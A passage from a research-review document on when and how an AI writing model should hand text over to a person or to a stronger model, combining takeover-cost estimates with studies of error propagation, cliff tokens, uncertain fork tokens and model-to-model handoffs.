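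This limit matters most while the person and the model are taking turns within a sentence. A monitor that took two seconds to decide after each of the person's words would be very irritating to use. At the start of a handover, the machine's speed hardly matters if the person is doing something else, because the text can't continue until they respond anyway.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) includes this wait in its cost model for agents that can either search for missing information or ask a human. Each period that a task remains unfinished has a cost, which is higher for urgent tasks. Each question has one cost for interrupting the human and another for the time they take to answer. If the agent finds the information itself and withdraws the question, it avoids the answering cost but not the interruption cost. All of these costs are assumptions, but the same division would suit a writing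 tool, where a notification that turns out to be unnecessary has still interrupted someone.

### Reading and correcting

Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, trained a model on eye-tracking records to predict how long people spend reading each word. They applied it to 496 news articles and to versions of the same articles rewritten by GPT-5.6 Terra. The predicted reading time averaged 233 milliseconds per word for the rewrites and 230 for the originals. The rewrites used longer and rarer words but were slightly shorter overall, so the predicted total was almost the same, at just under two minutes per article.

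These reading times are predictions, and nobody tracked readers' eyes on the rewritten articles. On unfamiliar human texts, the model's average error was 15 or 16 milliseconds per word, small enough for a rough estimate of handover costs. A more important concern is that people may not read at this speed when they have to continue or correct the text. Someone looking for a mistake probably reads more slowly and may need to go back.

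*Time Is Effort* (Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues, 2025) reports how long eight professional editors took to correct English sentences. Each of the 5,789 sentences came in three versions, the original and the outputs of two automatic grammar tools, and a different editor corrected each version. The editors took about 31 seconds per original sentence, or 1.9 seconds per word. They took about 27 seconds when a grammar tool had already corrected the sentence, so a competent first pass saved only about 4 seconds.

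At 1.9 seconds per word, correcting an average sentence of about 16 words took about 31 seconds. A person could read the sentence once in about 4 seconds, and spent the other 27 rereading it, deciding what to change and making the change. The tools were older and simpler than today's language models, and a good model's draft might need less work. But the gap is so large that reading speed alone must badly underestimate how long a difficult handover takes.

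Vadehra and colleagues then tried to predict editing time from the length of the sentence and the number and kind of changes. Rewriting a phrase added the most time, followed by changes to punctuation. Deciding whether the sentence was wrong also had a considerable effect. Their best models' predictions had a correlation of about 0.57 with the actual times, so they explained only about a third of the variation. These results are a further reason to distrust the word stroke ratio, which counts only typing.

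A better estimate could come from records of people editing. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) analyses 869 editing sessions on human and AI-generated abstracts, with a time stamp for every keystroke. The pause between opening a text and making the first change would reasonably measure how long a person needs to take over, although these editors saw the complete abstract and no model would continue the text after them.

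### Returning after an interruption

A person who has been following the text and then turns to other work has to find their place again. *Souffleur* (2026) measured this in spoken conversations with an AI assistant, comparing an ordinary chat display with one designed for quick glances. About two and a half minutes into the conversation, the researchers interrupted the participants for 60 to 74 seconds. Participants started talking again after a median of 2.9 seconds with the chat display and 3.3 seconds with the quick-glance display, a difference well within the range of chance. In 38 of 39 conversations, they went back to the topic they had left.

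Three seconds is encouraging, but it is probably close to the minimum time a handover takes. It is only how long people took to start speaking, and a speaker can start with a few easy words while still remembering the rest. They had also taken part in the conversation and had been away for only a minute. Someone asked to continue a letter they have never seen has to start by reading it.

In four of the experiment's conversations, the assistant treated the participant's first word after the break as a complete turn and replied within about two seconds. A writing tool could easily interrupt a person in the same way if its model resumed after their first token.

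Reading the prefix may not be enough either, because it doesn't show why the model wrote what it did. *Handoff Debt* (2026) examines this problem in programs that write computer code, where one program takes over another's unfinished task and has to work out what has already been done. The paper measures how many steps and how much text the second program needs to finish when it gets the unfinished code along with various extracts or summaries of the first program's record. A similar note, such as "the file gives two dates for the end of the contract", could help a person taking over a letter. The note would add a sentence to read but might save a search through the file.

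### When people step in by themselves

Many tools also let the person take over without being called by the monitor. The burden on the person then depends on when they notice a problem and how well they deal with it. The best data on this come from robot control rather than writing, but a stopped robot arm is much easier to notice than a paragraph that no longer makes a point.

In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks, for a total of 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. They watched on a screen and could take control with a 3D mouse at any time. The researchers also trained a separate program to estimate how close the robot was to completing its task, and used these estimates to judge each action by the robot or the person.

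People usually took over after the robot's progress had stalled or gone backwards over the previous few steps, rather than in response to a single bad action. The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times. A rule based on stalled progress identified 61 percent of the interventions in held-out data, compared with 45 percent for a rule based on single bad actions. Only 17.5 percent of the first rule's predictions and 11 percent of the second's were right. Participants were told to step in when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress, which may have encouraged this pattern.

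If writers behave similarly, a person watching a model will let a doubtful word pass and step in only when the paragraph is clearly going wrong. By then the person has more text to read and repair. A monitor that acts at the first doubtful token could avoid this, but it would also interrupt the person over many words they would have been happy to leave.

The corrections were often poor. A typical human correction left the robot about three times as many steps from its goal as the best possible action would have. In 30 percent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took control. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in 52 to 70 percent of corrections. The participants had experience controlling robots remotely, but they used a 3D mouse, which is much clumsier than a keyboard, so writers would probably do better. Even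 so, the results are a reason to doubt the assumption in the 200-token reply that the person is always right.

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) studies people working alongside programs that use websites. It records the ratio of human to machine steps, where in a task the human steps fall, and how often the person gives control back. Writing tools could collect comparable data quite easily. If they also recorded the time of each action, designers could see how long people read before they write and whether they return control.

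### Which costs are fixed and which grow

The takeover cost has so far been a single number, but the evidence suggests it has at least two parts. Noticing the request and turning to the text takes about the same time whether the prefix has 10 words or 1,000, while reading time grows with the number of words the person hasn't yet seen. Deciding what to write falls somewhere between the two. It may depend only on the current sentence if the problem is a spelling, or on the entire prefix if the problem is a contradiction. The effort also depends on how much control the person takes. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) ranks a simple pause as less mentally demanding than taking over in detail.

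The measurements can be combined into a rough formula:

takeover cost in seconds = 3 + 0.23 × unread words + time to decide

The 3 seconds come from the interrupted conversations and the 0.23 from the predicted reading times. The human time per token is 1.8 seconds, the time to type a five-letter word and a space at the TransType translators' speed of 0.304 seconds per character (6 × 0.304). The table leaves out the time to decide, which varies too much for a single figure, so all its takeover times are probably too low.

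| Unread words | Takeover cost in seconds | Takeover cost divided by the cost of typing one word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 4 |
| 58 | 16.3 | 9 |
| 150 | 37.5 | 21 |

The invented takeover cost of 4 is therefore about right for someone with one sentence to read. At 58 words the ratio reaches 9, and no single-token handover in the 200-token reply could save anything. That limit depends on the loss of 10 for each wrong token, which was also invented. Avoiding a wrong dose in a medical letter would easily be worth the time it takes to read the entire page.

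The total also depends on how much the person rereads. Suppose the reply has 150 words, and the monitor hands over eight times at equal intervals, the last time at the end. If the person reads only the new words each time, reading takes about 35 seconds in all. If they start from the beginning each time, they read 675 words, which takes about 155 seconds. The total is likely to be closer to 35 seconds if one person stays with the text, and closer to 155 if they do other work between handovers or a different colleague takes each one.

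## Whether one wrong token spoils what follows

The forward-looking rule is worth its extra work only if a wrong token harms the text after it; otherwise the one-step rule is enough. When errors do spread, an early handover may help more than a late one because it protects more text.

### Why small errors could add up quickly

The case for spreading comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's decisions, such as how to steer a car. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* how badly small errors can add up. Suppose the program makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as it stays in situations the expert would also have reached. The expert's examples cover only those situations. After its first mistake, the program may be somewhere the expert never went, and it could then get every remaining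 step wrong. In a task of T steps, a first mistake at the start can spoil T steps, one at the next step can spoil T − 1, and so on. The expected loss is therefore at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T × (T + 1) / 2

which grows with the square of the length. For example, take an error rate of 0.1 percent and assume that every token after the first mistake is wrong. A text of 200 tokens then has about 19 wrong tokens on average, and one of 400 tokens has about 71, nearly four times as many. If errors stayed local, the averages would be 0.2 and 0.4.

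A year later, Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, described a way to avoid this. The program acts, the expert says what they would have done in the situations the program reached, and the program trains on those answers too. The loss then grows roughly as u × ε × T, where T is the number of steps, ε is the error rate in the situations the program itself reaches, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the loss if the expert takes every later step. With u at 3 and an error rate of 1 percent, 200 steps have an expected loss of about 6. The loss stays proportional to the length only if u stays small. If nobody can undo a mistake, u can be as large as the number of steps left, and the loss can again grow with the square of the length.

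The expert in this result corrects the program during training, not during use. But u also matters to a monitor, because it measures how much damage a wrong token does when a competent writer continues from it.

Language models have the same weakness in principle. During training, a model predicts each token from a correct prefix, even if it would have written something else. In use, it continues from its own tokens, including its mistakes. This mismatch is called exposure bias, and *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) credits Bengio and colleagues with formalising it in 2015. Many newer models also train on their own answers, which a program checks. This should reduce the mismatch, because the model practises continuing from its own prefixes.

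### The 1 percent argument and the reply

A simpler argument is often used to show that long outputs are bound to fail. If each token has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a 200-token text is free of faults with probability 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the length at which the chance of a faultless result falls to some level s:

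length = ln(s) / ln(p)

where p is the chance that each step is right. With p at 0.99, the chance of a faultless text falls to one half after 69 tokens. With p at 0.999, it takes 693.

This argument can't show whether one error leads to others, because it assumes that errors are independent. At a 1 percent error rate, a 200-token text has two wrong tokens on average, and if both errors are local, a person can fix two words. The whole text fails only if any single error is enough to ruin it and the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues say openly that they make both assumptions for illustration, and in their own experiments the error rate is not constant.

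The usual reply is that errors are not independent, many tokens hardly matter and models can correct themselves. Arbuzov and colleagues express part of it as a formula with two error rates:

chance of no error = (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_other)^(n − k)

Of the n tokens, k are key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and these have the higher error rate e_key. Grammar and context largely determine the others. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an estimate that about 9 percent of the tokens in natural text depend on distant context, which would be about 18 in a 200-token reply.

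Concentrating the errors in a few tokens doesn't help by itself. If the two expected errors both fall among the 18 key tokens, each key token has a 1 in 9 chance of being wrong, and the chance of a faultless reply is (8/9)^18, or 12 percent, slightly worse than before. The formula gives better results only if k, the number of key tokens, grows more slowly than the text. If a text of 2,000 tokens still had only 18 key tokens, its chance of being faultless would stay at 12 percent, while a uniform error rate would reduce it almost to zero. Arbuzov and colleagues propose that k does grow slowly, but acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. The 9 percent figure doesn't support their proposal, because a constant share of key tokens means that k grows in proportion to the text.

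The point about independence is stronger, but it supports the view that errors spread. If errors come in runs of four, the same average of two errors per reply leaves about 61 percent of replies faultless. This share is higher than with independent errors only because one error leads to three more. Arbuzov and colleagues describe this pattern, saying that a synonym or a grammatical slip has no later effect, but after a mistake at a key token the model continues fluently from the wrong claim.

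### Single tokens that decide a solution

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the most direct measurements in *Cliff Tokens*. They took 1,610 solutions to mathematics problems, written by seven models with at most 8 billion parameters. At each position, they had the model that wrote the solution finish it 64 times and counted how often the answer was right. A cliff token is one where this success rate drops by more than 0.1 plus a margin for chance.

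In one solution, Llama-3.1-8B factorised 1,092 but wrote a second 7 in place of the 3. The problem asked for the sum of the distinct prime factors, so the model answered 22 instead of 25, even though it added correctly.

Ko and colleagues took wrong solutions with at least one cliff token and restarted the model just before the first one and just after it. On a set of simple arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 60 percent of the time when it restarted before the cliff token and 23 percent when it restarted after. Restarting before the token worked better in nearly every comparison.

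This is strong evidence that one token can do lasting damage, but it doesn't show that most errors do. Ko and colleagues picked these tokens because the success rate had dropped there, and only 358 of the 1,610 solutions contained one. About a third of those 358 still ended with the right answer. In one solution by Qwen3-4B, the success rate fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. The model then wrote "But wait" and began to check its arithmetic, and the rate rose to 0.80.

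Neither cliff token in that solution was the arithmetic mistake itself. This is a problem for a monitor trained on tokens that people have marked as wrong, because the best place to hand over may be a token that nobody would mark.

The cliff tokens also point to a problem with the first view, because the model was often almost certain of them. In Qwen3-8B, 48 percent were the model's top choice with a probability above 0.99, so a confidence threshold would miss nearly half of the places where help was most valuable. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 22 percent, and sampling had picked another 53 percent over the model's top choice. Changing the sampling rule might prevent many of those without calling anyone. In both model families, the share of near-certain cliff tokens rose with model size, which suggests that confidence may be less useful for finding cliff tokens in larger models.

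### Errors that make later errors more likely

A wrong number can spoil an answer even if the model carries out every later step correctly. Sinha and colleagues tested whether seeing its own mistakes also makes a model more likely to make new ones.

In one experiment, models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families received a list of words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model got one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time, but even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below half within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 0.99 per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

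A wrong total makes all later totals wrong, so Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had. Accuracy still fell as the task went on. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. When the history had no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. The more errors they put into the history, the lower the accuracy at turn 100, including in larger models.

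This would make it more valuable for a monitor to prevent an error, because a clean prefix helps every later step. However, Sinha and colleagues report that earlier mistakes did not affect models that reason at length before answering, and such models are now common. The task is also unusually repetitive, with up to a hundred earlier answers in the same format for the model to imitate. An error in the second paragraph of a letter is a much weaker example to copy.

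### Uncertain tokens where reasoning branches

Some tokens matter because they set the direction of the text that follows. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), Wang, Yu and colleagues measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition math problems. About half the tokens had entropy close to zero, and only a fifth had more than about 0.97 bits, roughly the entropy of a coin toss. The tokens with the highest average entropy were words such as "however", "because" and "suppose", which begin a new step or change the direction of the reasoning. Those with the lowest were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas. Wang and colleagues call the uncertain tokens forks.

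To check that forks matter, the researchers changed the temperature separately at the forks and at the other tokens. Lowering it at the forks hurt the scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it moderately at the forks improved the scores, while raising it elsewhere could make the model write nonsense.

Both results bear on the claim that many tokens hardly matter. The low-entropy tokens clearly matter, since random errors there ruined the output, but the model rarely gets them wrong without added randomness. At the forks, extra randomness helped, so high entropy there is not a sign of a mistake. A monitor that handed over at every fork would interrupt the person at a fifth of all tokens, often where the model benefits from the freedom to try different routes.

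Su, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding*, put this to use by training a small program to choose the temperature before each token. On a set of mathematics problems, it improved accuracy by up to 10.2 percent over the best fixed setting, without changing the language model. During training they ignored positions where the top token had a probability above 0.95, because the program learned little from them. Such a position can still be a cliff, as the results for Qwen3-8B show, but changing the temperature would rarely change the token there.

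### Choosing a better token at a fork

In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of token at a single uncertain position affects whether the final answer is right. At 500 such positions, one per mathematics problem, they took every next token to which Qwen3-1.7B gave a probability of at least 0.01, usually about five, and had the model finish the solution 128 times from each. The best and worst candidates at a position differed by an average of 7.3 percentage points in how often they led to a right answer. Some of this gap is luck, because the highest and lowest of five noisy estimates differ even when the candidates are equally good. But when Yang and colleagues simulated equally good candidates 5,000 times, they always got less variation than they had observed.

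The researchers then trained a probe, a simple formula that uses the model's internal activity to estimate which candidate is best. When two candidates differed by at least 8 points, a good version of the probe ranked them correctly about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Ranking them by the model's probabilities was correct 52 percent of the time.

In the final test, the model wrote the first 4,000 tokens of each solution as usual. Over the next 4,000, the probe could choose the token at up to 64 uncertain positions. The model then finished the solution without help, 128 times for each of two runs on 100 problems. No person took part, and all the candidate tokens came from the model.

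| How the token was chosen | Right answers (%) | Gain over ordinary sampling (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 50.21 | – | – |
| Most probable candidate | 50.56 | 0.35 | −3.47 to 4.18 |
| Random candidate | 51.84 | 1.63 | −2.03 to 5.30 |
| Probe | 54.51 | 4.30 | 0.60 to 8.28 |

The probe probably improves on ordinary sampling, though the interval for its gain starts not far above zero. Its lead of 2.67 points over picking a random candidate could be due to chance. With limits of 8, 16 and 32 interventions, the gains were smaller, and all their intervals included zero.

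The test shows that the effects of choices at forks last to the end of a solution. It also suggests that most of these effects are small, since up to 64 choices together gained about 4 points. A better probe might gain more, and a person could suggest a token that was not among the model's candidates. But the gain would have to be much larger to justify having a person read thousands of tokens of mathematics and step in up to 64 times.

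### Letting a weak model write part of a strong model's text

Du and colleagues reversed the usual handover. They took 1,758 correct solutions written by a 72-billion-parameter model, cut each at its midpoint and had a smaller model write the next few tokens. The large model then finished the solution. If errors spread badly, even a few tokens from the smaller model should noticeably reduce accuracy. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with letting the large model finish alone.

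| Tokens written by the small model | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.09 | −0.30 | −0.06 |
| 8 | −0.86 | −0.71 | −0.18 |
| 16 | −2.19 | −1.37 | −0.22 |
| 32 | −4.53 | −2.43 | −0.55 |
| 64 | −9.44 | −4.68 | −1.50 |

One token from the smallest model made no measurable difference. This is limited evidence that errors stay local, because the two models usually choose the same token. If they differ at about 6 or 7 percent of positions, in line with the match rate of 92 to 95 percent, the margin of error still allows an average loss of around 7 points each time they differ.

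For contributions of 16 tokens or more, doubling the length roughly doubled the loss, whereas in Ross and Bagnell's worst case it would have quadrupled. This fits their later result that loss grows in proportion to length when a competent writer can recover from the mistakes. The large model evidently repaired some of the damage or worked around it. When the smallest model wrote the whole second half, without any later repair, accuracy fell by 37.64 points.

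Du and colleagues also checked whether the number of difficult tokens in the second half predicted the size of that fall. They counted a token as difficult if only the larger models could reproduce it. The correlation across problems was only 0.195. The number of places where a weak writer is likely to slip is therefore a poor guide to how much damage the slips will do. This is a reason to judge a handover by its effect on the result.

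### Which texts the evidence covers

There is good evidence that one wrong token can spoil what follows in mathematics. Later steps reuse earlier numbers, and the experiments with cliff tokens show that changing one token can more than halve the chance of a right answer. CITER's advantage from looking ahead on questions whose answers a program can check also suggests this.

The evidence is thinner for computer code. Du and colleagues included 136 programming problems, but they report the losses from short contributions only for all 1,758 problems together, most of which were school arithmetic. Accuracy fell by 41 points when the smallest model wrote the second half of a program, but that figure doesn't separate the spread of early errors from new mistakes by a weak model.

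None of these experiments covers letters, summaries, translations or conversations, so they don't establish that errors spread there. Some errors probably do. If a letter gives the wrong end date for a contract and then calculates a payment from it, the error carries into the payment. But a clumsy adjective in the first line probably has no effect on the last. The one-step rule is therefore a sensible default for ordinary prose, with a higher loss for names, figures and other claims that the rest of the text will rely on.

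Even in mathematics, the spread of errors doesn't necessarily make early handovers more useful. Yang and colleagues found that the gap between the best and worst candidates stayed at about 6 to 8 points throughout the first 8,000 tokens, with no clear trend. Ross and Bagnell's bound sums the loss over every step, so an early mistake can add more to the total than a late one. But a mathematics problem has one final answer, which a late mistake can ruin just as badly, and after an early mistake the model has more time to correct it. Position should matter more in a long letter or report, where every wrong sentence counts separately, but only if errors spread.

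## How long each handover should last

A designer has to decide how much the person writes at each handover, as well as where to hand over. The person could write one token, a word or phrase, one step of the work, or everything that remains. A step might be a sentence in a letter or an action in a household task.

The first comparison uses the 200-token reply, with costs of 4 per takeover, 1 per human token and 10 per wrong token, and assumes that the monitor hands over halfway through.

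| Length of handover | Tokens the person writes | Cost | Wrong tokens it must prevent to be worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| A short phrase | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| One sentence | 20 | 24 | 3 |
| Everything that remains | 100 | 104 | 11 |

Only 4 percent of the model's tokens are wrong, so the second half should contain about four errors, too few to justify having the person write all of it. An average sentence contains less than one error, so handing over a whole sentence makes sense only where errors cluster. Based on these figures, the shortest handovers look best, provided that people can write single tokens.

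### Why a token is an awkward unit for a person

Suppose the model has written "the low" and the monitor hands over to a person for one token. The person can't tell whether "low" is a complete word or the start of "lower". If they would have preferred "high", they can't change it, because the basic loop has no step for going back. They also have to read the prefix, even if they add only two letters.

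In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people repeatedly guess the next token of a web text and showed them the right token after each guess. The participants were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Seven of them made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and did no better than average.

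The low accuracy doesn't mean that people write badly, since a guess counted as wrong even if it would have fitted the sentence. The time is more relevant here, at about 36 seconds per token, which is 20 times as long as typing a word at the TransType translators' speed. Guessing what someone else wrote is probably slower than choosing one's own word, but the gap is very large.

A handover that ends in the middle of a token can also make the model's next prediction worse. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model a text ending in "natural language processin". The model gave "g" a probability of 0.002. "Processing" had always been a single token in its training text, so the broken-up spelling was evidence that the word was something else.

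People writing English can usually avoid stopping in the middle of a token by ending on a complete word and leaving out the space, because the space normally belongs to the next token. In Chinese, 14 to 25 percent of word boundaries fall inside a token, depending on the model. German compounds and computer code have the same problem. When Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence and ended the prefix at a word boundary inside a token, accuracy fell by 60 to 95 percent. A method that considers every way of dividing the typed text into tokens restored it to 100 percent.

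A writing tool can therefore let people type normally and handle the tokens itself. The smallest sensible handover to a person is a word or a short phrase, which, according to the table, costs only slightly more than handing over a single token.

### One long handover or several short ones

Let k be the takeover cost and c the per-token human cost. If the person corrects m tokens in separate handovers, the total is m(k + c). If they write one stretch of s tokens that covers all m errors, the total is k + sc. The stretch is cheaper when

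k + sc < mk + mc

Subtracting k from both sides and dividing by c gives

s < m + (m − 1)k/c

With k = 4 and c = 1, five one-token handovers cost 25, while one stretch of 12 tokens costs 16. The single stretch costs less until it reaches 21 tokens, where the costs are equal. Each handover avoided saves 4, the cost of four extra tokens.

The same reasoning applies to each gap between two errors. If the gap contains fewer than k/c good tokens, the person should keep writing; otherwise, the model should write it. Eight errors spread evenly over 200 tokens are about 25 tokens apart, so a separate handover for each error is better.

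The ratio k/c depends heavily on whether the person stays with the text. The earlier estimates were 3 seconds to return to a text, 0.23 seconds to read a word and 1.8 seconds to type one. Someone still watching takes 1.8g seconds to write through a gap of g words, or 3 + 0.23g seconds to leave the gap to the model and come back, so writing is quicker only for a gap of one word. If the next handover goes to a colleague who has to read 150 words first, the takeover takes 37.5 seconds, and the first person can write through gaps of up to 20 words in less time.

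The formula leaves out the risk that the person rewrites tokens that were fine. In the stretch of 12 tokens, seven needed no correction. If the person is wrong one time in ten, each token they write has an expected loss of 1 on top of the cost of 1 for writing it, and the break-even length drops from 21 tokens to 13. Even an equally good replacement may be unwelcome if it changes the tone halfway through a sentence.

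The formula also assumes that the monitor correctly predicts where all five errors will be. If the first correction prevented two of the others, three short handovers would be enough, and they would cost 15, less than the 16 for the stretch.

### Deciding when to give control back

Not all of this can be predicted in advance, so the monitor could leave the length open and determine when to end the handover while it is under way. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) tried this with robots. It measures the human's burden much as the formula above does, as the time per switch multiplied by the number of switches, plus the time spent on actions. Ten takeovers of two actions each and two takeovers of ten actions each both involve 20 actions, but the first has 20 switches and the second has 4, counting both directions.

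LazyDAgger hands control to the human when it predicts that the robot's action would differ from the human's by more than a threshold. It then compares each human action with the one the robot would have taken, and returns control only when the difference falls below a lower threshold, so that control doesn't keep switching back and forth.

Hoque and colleagues tested this on a real robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of cloth under human supervision. SafeDAgger, an older method that uses the same threshold in both directions, succeeded in 2 of 10 trials, with 53 switches and 34 human actions. LazyDAgger succeeded in 8 of 10, with 21 switches and 43 human actions. It needed nine more actions but 32 fewer switches, so it was less work for the supervisor if a switch took more than 9/32 (about 0.28) times as long as an action.

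The difference in success matters more than the saving. SafeDAgger often returned control to the robot before it had finished the difficult part, and half the trials ran out of permitted actions. A writer who fixes one word of a muddled sentence and leaves the rest to the model may well have the same problem.

While the person types, a writing tool could make a similar comparison by computing what the model would have written. Requiring exact matches before handing back to the model would be too strict, because GPT-3's top prediction matched human text only 56 percent of the time in Shlegeris and colleagues' experiment. If matches were independent, three in a row would occur at only about 18 percent of positions, and the person would often keep writing long after the model could have taken over. The probability the model assigns to the person's words might be a better signal.

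### One step or everything that remains

In *TACIT-SWITCH*, Lei and Huang (2026) studied permanent handovers, where the helper finishes the task, as in Rayan and Tewari's one-time rule. A small language model starts each task, and a larger one stands in for the person.

After each action, their monitor adds up signs of trouble, such as repeated or invalid actions, uncertainty and stalled progress. It then calculates

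score = chance that the large model can do the task × chance that the trouble has reached the point where it should take over

and hands over permanently when the score reaches a set level, say 0.3. If the two chances are 0.8 and 0.5, the score is 0.4 and the large model takes over. If the large model has only a 0.2 chance of doing the task, the score can never exceed 0.2, and the small model keeps going however badly it is doing.

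To train the monitor, Lei and Huang had both models attempt each task from the beginning. When only the large model succeeded, a third model read the small model's record and marked when a handover would have been useful and not too late. This takes far fewer runs than testing a handover at every step. However, a model that can do a task from the beginning may not be able to rescue a half-finished attempt.

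They first compared the rules in a numerical simulation of ten-step tasks, where a step by the large model cost three times as much as one by the small model. At nearly the same total cost, the permanent rule succeeded in 73.5 percent of tasks, compared with 66.1 percent for making one decision after a fixed number of steps, 63.0 percent for handing over single steps, and 62.4 percent for choosing one model before the task began.

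The next table shows results with real models on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld and 67 data-analysis tasks in DABench. The large model had 27 billion parameters. The numbers in brackets are the average compute per task, based on each model's size and how many times it was called.

| Test and small model | Small model alone | One step at a time | Permanent handover | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
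| ALFWorld, 4 billion parameters | 1.5% (49) | 23.1% (126) | 48.5% (191) | 50.7% (231) |
| ALFWorld, 9 billion | 12.7% (102) | 31.3% (168) | 45.5% (165) | 50.7% (231) |
| DABench, 9 billion | 59.7% (13) | 67.2% (24) | 73.1% (20) | 68.7% (39) |

The second row gives the fairest comparison, because the two kinds of handover cost almost the same. The permanent rule solved 14 percentage points more tasks. The published costs imply that it used about 38 model calls per task instead of 51, so finishing sooner seems to have offset the cost of the larger model's extra work. On DABench, the two rules differed by only four tasks.

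The rules differed in the information they used as well as in the length of the handover. The one-step rule used only the latest sign of trouble, while the permanent rule used everything since the start and features of the task. A one-step rule with the same information might do better. Lei and Huang also acknowledge that brief help can be the better choice when the small model could then continue alone.

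Small models that fail nearly every household task make a permanent handover look attractive, but a model that makes occasional mistakes in a letter is a different case. Suppose n tokens remain and a share e of them will be wrong. Correcting each error separately costs n × e × (k + c), even with a perfect monitor, while finishing the text costs k + n × c. In a long text, the single k hardly matters, so finishing is cheaper when

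e > c / (k + c)

With a takeover cost of k = 4 and c = 1, having the person finish the text is better than correcting single tokens only if more than 20 percent of the remaining tokens would be wrong. Raising k to 9 lowers this threshold to 10 percent. The threshold stays at 10 percent for higher values of k, because a single correction then costs more than the error it removes, and the alternative to finishing is to leave the errors in place.

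The example model's error rate of 4 percent of tokens is well below either threshold. Handing over the rest of its text would make sense only if errors were about to become much more common or much more serious.

### What a successor gains or loses from unfinished work

Someone who takes over permanently also inherits the work done so far. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects models that repair software. It used the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified and two pairs of models. One pair was Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, and the other was GPT-5.6 Luna and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

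They tried seven switch points, based on the lengths of the first model's runs when it worked alone on tasks of similar difficulty. About 5 percent of those runs had ended by the earliest point, and about half had ended by the latest. The second model always received the edited files, either with the full record of the first model's reasoning and actions, with a summary, or alone. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

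| Condition | Claude, weak to strong | GPT, weak to strong | Claude, strong to weak | GPT, strong to weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 60.7% ($0.40) | 58.7% ($0.06) | 54.6% ($0.41) | 63.6% ($0.05) |
| Strong model alone | 79.2% ($0.72) | 83.7% ($0.47) | 75.8% ($0.85) | 85.8% ($0.47) |
| Switch with full record | 69.2% ($1.61) | 67.5% ($0.36) | 65.6% ($0.51) | 81.0% ($0.41) |
| Switch with first model's summary | 71.8% ($0.75) | 68.8% ($0.27) | 66.8% ($0.52) | 79.8% ($0.43) |
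| Switch with files only | 72.4% ($0.81) | 79.7% ($0.50) | 60.9% ($0.59) | 75.4% ($0.43) |
| Abandon the work and restart with strong model | 79.2% ($0.90) | 83.7% ($0.51) | – | – |

The results for the single models differ between columns because each comparison covers only the tasks still unfinished at the switch. Ganz and colleagues calculated the last row from separate runs by adding the cost of the abandoned work to the cost of a fresh attempt.

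When a strong model took over from a weak one with the full record, it recovered less than half of the difference in success between them (47 percent for Claude and 36 percent for GPT). For Claude, discarding the weak model's work and starting again would have been cheaper and more successful. Keeping the files but removing the record also helped, by 3.1 percentage points for Claude and 12.2 for GPT, both statistically significant.

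The pattern reversed when a strong model handed over to a weaker one. Without the strong model's record, the weaker model solved about 5 percentage points fewer tasks in both pairs. Ganz and colleagues conclude that a strong model's record helps a weaker successor, but a weak model's record hinders a stronger one. The weaker model also needed 1.6 to 2 times as many steps when it had only the files as when it had a summary, probably because it had to repeat work.

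*Handoff Debt* seems to conflict with the first of these results, since its successors solved 6 to 15 percentage points more tasks with the full record than with the files alone. But all its models were of similar size, so no successor was clearly stronger than its predecessor. The successor that had solved the fewest tasks from the files alone gained the most. With the full record, successors also needed 57 to 59 percent fewer actions and observations.

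The better direction to switch also depended on when the important information arrived. In conversations that revealed the requirements one at a time, switching from the weak Claude model to the strong one recovered 86 percent of the difference in success, compared with 31 percent for switching from strong to weak. Only the second model saw the complete request, so it helped to have the stronger model second.

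### What this means for people

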